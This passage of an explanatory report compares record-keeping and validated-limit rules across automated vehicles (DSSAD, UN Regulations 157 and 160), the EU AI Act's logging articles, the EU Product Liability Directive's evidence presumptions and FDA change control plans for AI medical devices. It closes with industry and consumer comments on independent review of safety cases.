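| Any of the three | An "ODD exit" event, if the car noticed one | Evidence that the car could have noticed |

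The last row is weak evidence because the car records an exit only when its own software detects one, so the absence of a recorded exit has the same weakness as a silent monitor. A taxi that mistakes heavy rain for light rain drives on and records no exit. The images are better evidence because a person can look at them and disagree with the software, but they exist only around a trigger. If the taxi swerves and a cyclist falls without touching it, there may be no recording, only the list of events.

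Even so, this is a large improvement on ordinary crash recorders. UN Regulation No. 160, which governs them, excludes the vehicle's location and the date and time of the event from the recorded data (2021 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws). Nobody could establish which road the car was on from such a recorder alone.

The record must also be readable. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for data that can be retrieved through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. Such an interface might have spared the Benavides family's lawyers the search for someone who could extract the Tesla snapshot. Sidley adds that the manufacturer must explain how to interpret the data.

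The record should also identify the software. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, already requires that an investigator can tell which software was present at each recorded event. That requirement covers the second part of the operator's claim for cars more directly than either draft logging format does for agents.

The list of data may grow. In early 2026, the European Commission and Japan each made proposals for a second phase of DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists these alongside objections or comments from the car industry on how long the recordings should be.

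### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which it leaves to vehicle law. Its logging duties apply to other "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. In insurance, the high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, such as using AI to set a customer's life insurance premium. It doesn't cover household claims, so the logging duties wouldn't apply to the invented insurer's agent.

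Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to monitoring in operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same retention duty on the deployer and requires it to use the system according to the provider's instructions. Banks and insurers keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

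Article 12 doesn't specify most of what an investigator would ask about, including whether the log must contain the input, the output or the model version, how often the system must write to it, and how anyone could detect a later edit. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The minimum doesn't cover searches that found nobody, so the log would not help anyone work out how often the system missed.

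Technical standards are supposed to specify what the logs must contain. Leaving this to standards is defensible, because a statute is slow to amend and a log that suits a face search would be useless for pricing a life insurance policy. But it means a provider could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to say which configuration produced a particular decision.

The duty to follow instructions comes closer to requiring use within validated limits. Under Article 13, those instructions must include the accuracy for which the provider has tested and validated the system, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. If the provider tested the life insurer's model only on applicants aged 18 to 65 and states this in the instructions, using it to set a premium for a 70-year-old falls outside the instructions. The insurer could prove whether each applicant was in that age range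 by storing their age with the decision. But no article requires logging whether each use followed the instructions, so the insurer has to arrange that itself.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Listed uses such as life insurance now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by the relevant deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

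### When a missing record counts against the manufacturer

The AI Act specifies which records companies must keep. The consequences if a company can't produce those records in court depend on liability law, which the EU has also rewritten. Under the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which counts software as a product, a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

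The directive would not cover the disputed $4,800 payment. It compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with some exceptions for professional use. A wrongful payment or refusal causes only financial loss, to the insurer or the customer respectively. The directive's recitals, its explanatory introduction, exclude such loss unless it results from one of the listed harms. The customer would have to rely on national contract and insurance law. The European Commission proposed separate rules on evidence in claims about careless use of AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw them.

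The directive does cover damage to a family's home when an AI device fails to shut off the water after a pipe bursts. Suppose a company sells a device that uses an AI model to listen for bursts in a house's water pipes and shuts off the water when it detects one. The manual limits it to water pressures of 2 to 6 bar. A pipe bursts one night, the device leaves the water on for four hours, and the flood does €30,000 of damage. The family can sue the manufacturer. If their insurer has already paid for the damage, it can usually take over their claim and sue instead.

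By default, Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Photographs prove the damage. The defect is harder to prove, because the pressure might have been 8 bar or somebody might have switched the device off. A log on the manufacturer's server would settle both points, but the family can't see it.

Article 9 lets the family ask the court for the company's evidence. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, and the plumber's report and the device's receipt may suffice. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form the family can understand.

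The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both in these situations, and the company may then try to prove the opposite:

| What has happened | What the court presumes | In the flooded house |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect | The company withholds the log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | Defect | The law required a log and the device can't make one |
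| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | Defect | The device ignores a burst it plainly should have caught |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A device that ignores bursts lets a house flood |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The family would have to explain how the model works |

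If the company has the log and withholds it, the court presumes a defect under the first row and then the causal link under the fourth. The family would win unless the company could prove its case with other evidence.

The outcome is less clear if the log no longer exists. The company would argue that a deleted log was not "at its disposal", so the first row doesn't apply. National courts will have to decide whether to accept that argument, especially if the company deleted the log after learning of the flood. The second row may help the family instead. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means of logging its operation, which could cover a car without the recorder required by vehicle law. But the example concerns products that can't log at all, so a company that recorded everything and then lost one file could argue that its product complied.

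The last row is probably the most important for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and list having to explain an AI system's inner workings among the difficulties a claimant may face. The family would still need to show that a defect was likely. They would have a fair chance of doing so with a confirmed burst, power to the house all night and a device that did nothing.

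The missing log also leaves the company with little evidence to rebut the presumption. It could cite its tests, in which the device missed, say, 2 of 4,000 bursts, but an average is a poor guide to what happened in one burst. A log entry showing 8 bar would have been far more useful.

An operator usually wants to prove that its system was within its limits, but the manufacturer in this example may prefer to prove that its product was outside them, because a failure within the limits looks like a defect. Tesla made a similar argument about its inattentive driver. This argument isn't a complete defence under the directive, since courts also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Few families know their water pressure, so a court might ask why the device didn't measure it and sound an alarm. To be safe, the manufacturer needs a record good enough to prove whether the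 device was within its limits or outside them.

US federal courts are more lenient than the EU about lost electronic records. Under their Rule 37(e), a judge may let a jury presume that a lost record was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The EU's first presumption does not require intent. A company that simply can't find its log, as Tesla said of its snapshot, would therefore be at greater legal risk in Europe, at least if the log turned out to exist.

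The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but claims can arrive much later. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. A company that deleted its logs on the first permitted day would comply with the Act but could be sued years later without those logs as evidence. It would be better to keep the logs of any incident until the deadline for a claim has passed, and delete routine ones earlier.

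### How medical devices change within limits

Medical regulators have dealt with validated conditions for decades. A manufacturer tests a device for an intended use, such as finding tumours in chest scans of adults, and in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it for that use. Retraining software makes this harder, because each new version could need new permission.

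The FDA's answer is a "predetermined change control plan". In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), the agency asks for three things in the plan:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the update reaches users.
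3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without asking the FDA again, provided it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

Suppose a plan lets a manufacturer retrain its classifier for a second brand of scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 92% of tumours in 500 fresh scans. The new version finds 470, or 94%, and the manufacturer releases it as version 5. A year later, version 5 misses a patient's tumour on a scan from that brand. An investigator can trace the version in the hospital's record to the test report, and the report to the plan the FDA reviewed. If version 5 had found only 450, or 90%, releasing it would have breached the plan, and the investigator could see that from the same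 documents.

The plan deals with the first two parts of the operator's claim better than anything in the AI Act's logging article. The limits, the permitted changes and the pass mark are all set before the change is made, so nobody can choose them to suit the result. The other parts still depend on the hospital, because the plan doesn't show whether this patient was an adult or whether the scan was too blurred to read.

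If an agent updates its memory after every claim, the insurer couldn't run 500 tests each time. But it could write a plan for the changes its staff make, such as new instructions or a new model, and set the tests and pass marks in advance. As under the FDA's rules, somebody other than the developers would need to approve the plan, because otherwise the developers could write an easier one.

### The dispute over records and reviewers

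In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation. Two commenters have very different views, but both support parts of the draft and want a measurable definition of the comparison with a careful human driver.

Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organisation, wants independent assessment of safety cases. It warns that they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also wants each incident report to state whether the system was outside its ODD, whether a relevant part failed, whether the car prompted a person to take over or brought itself to a safe stop, and whether someone was assisting it remotely.

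Consumer Reports also asks for the miles driven with the system on, which would help in comparing crash rates inside and outside the domain. Suppose 2 of 20 reported crashes happened outside it. If the cars drove 1% of their distance outside the domain, crashes were about 11 times as frequent per kilometre there as inside. If they drove 10% of it outside, the rates were equal. The comparison requires the distance to be split by domain, which is slightly more than Consumer Reports requests.

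The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers and their suppliers, urged the United States to vote for the regulation but objected to much of the paperwork. It argues that extensive documentation can take up engineers' time and slow improvements without making vehicles safer. It also points out that the draft requires tests of "reasonably foreseeable" situations without saying how many are enough, which it says creates "an infinite test space". That criticism is fair, and applies even more to agents than to cars. But if the regulation doesn't say how many tests are enough, a manufacturer could also stop early, so the omission is as much a reason to set a clear minimum as to require fewer tests.

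The Alliance sees less need for detailed rules on the operational design domain because it believes manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define it precisely: a loose definition means more validation. That incentive depends on someone else checking the validation. A manufacturer that can approve its own evidence gains from a broad domain, since it can sell the system for more roads and its cars will seldom be outside the domain. The Alliance also asks for a practical way to change a domain without certifying the whole vehicle again, and a plan like the FDA's would provide one.

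The Alliance wants companies to be allowed to use their own staff as independent reviewers, if those staff are organisationally separate. It says that outside reviewers would need access to secrets and may be scarce, and that no country yet has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. The shortage is a serious obstacle, but a claimant has little reason to trust a reviewer whom the manufacturer employs. Even outside reviewers are less credible when the company sets their terms, as OpenAI did for the researchers from METR and Redwood.

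The Alliance's most important objection for litigation is that safety cases, incident reports and DSSAD data would together create an extensive body of evidence against manufacturers. US courts give claimants wide access to a company's documents. The Alliance wants internal safety analyses protected from use in court as admissions. It also complains that the draft opens DSSAD data to "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying what legal process they need.

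A definition would be easy to add and would protect drivers as well as companies. There is also a case for protecting analyses, because engineers who expect a lawyer to read every doubt may stop writing doubts down. Extending that protection to the recordings would defeat their purpose. US law on air accidents bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on probable cause in suits for damages, but allows its investigators' factual reports as evidence. A similar rule for automated driving could protect a manufacturer's internal discussion of a crash while leaving the claimant the images, the list of events and the software version.

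Neither organisation gives a figure for these costs, and the Alliance points to an acknowledgement in the regulation's preamble that such data are lacking. The recorder should add a fairly modest cost, since an automated car already has the cameras and sensors. The safety case and the audits require years of skilled work, and a small manufacturer would have to spread that expense over far fewer vehicles than a large one.
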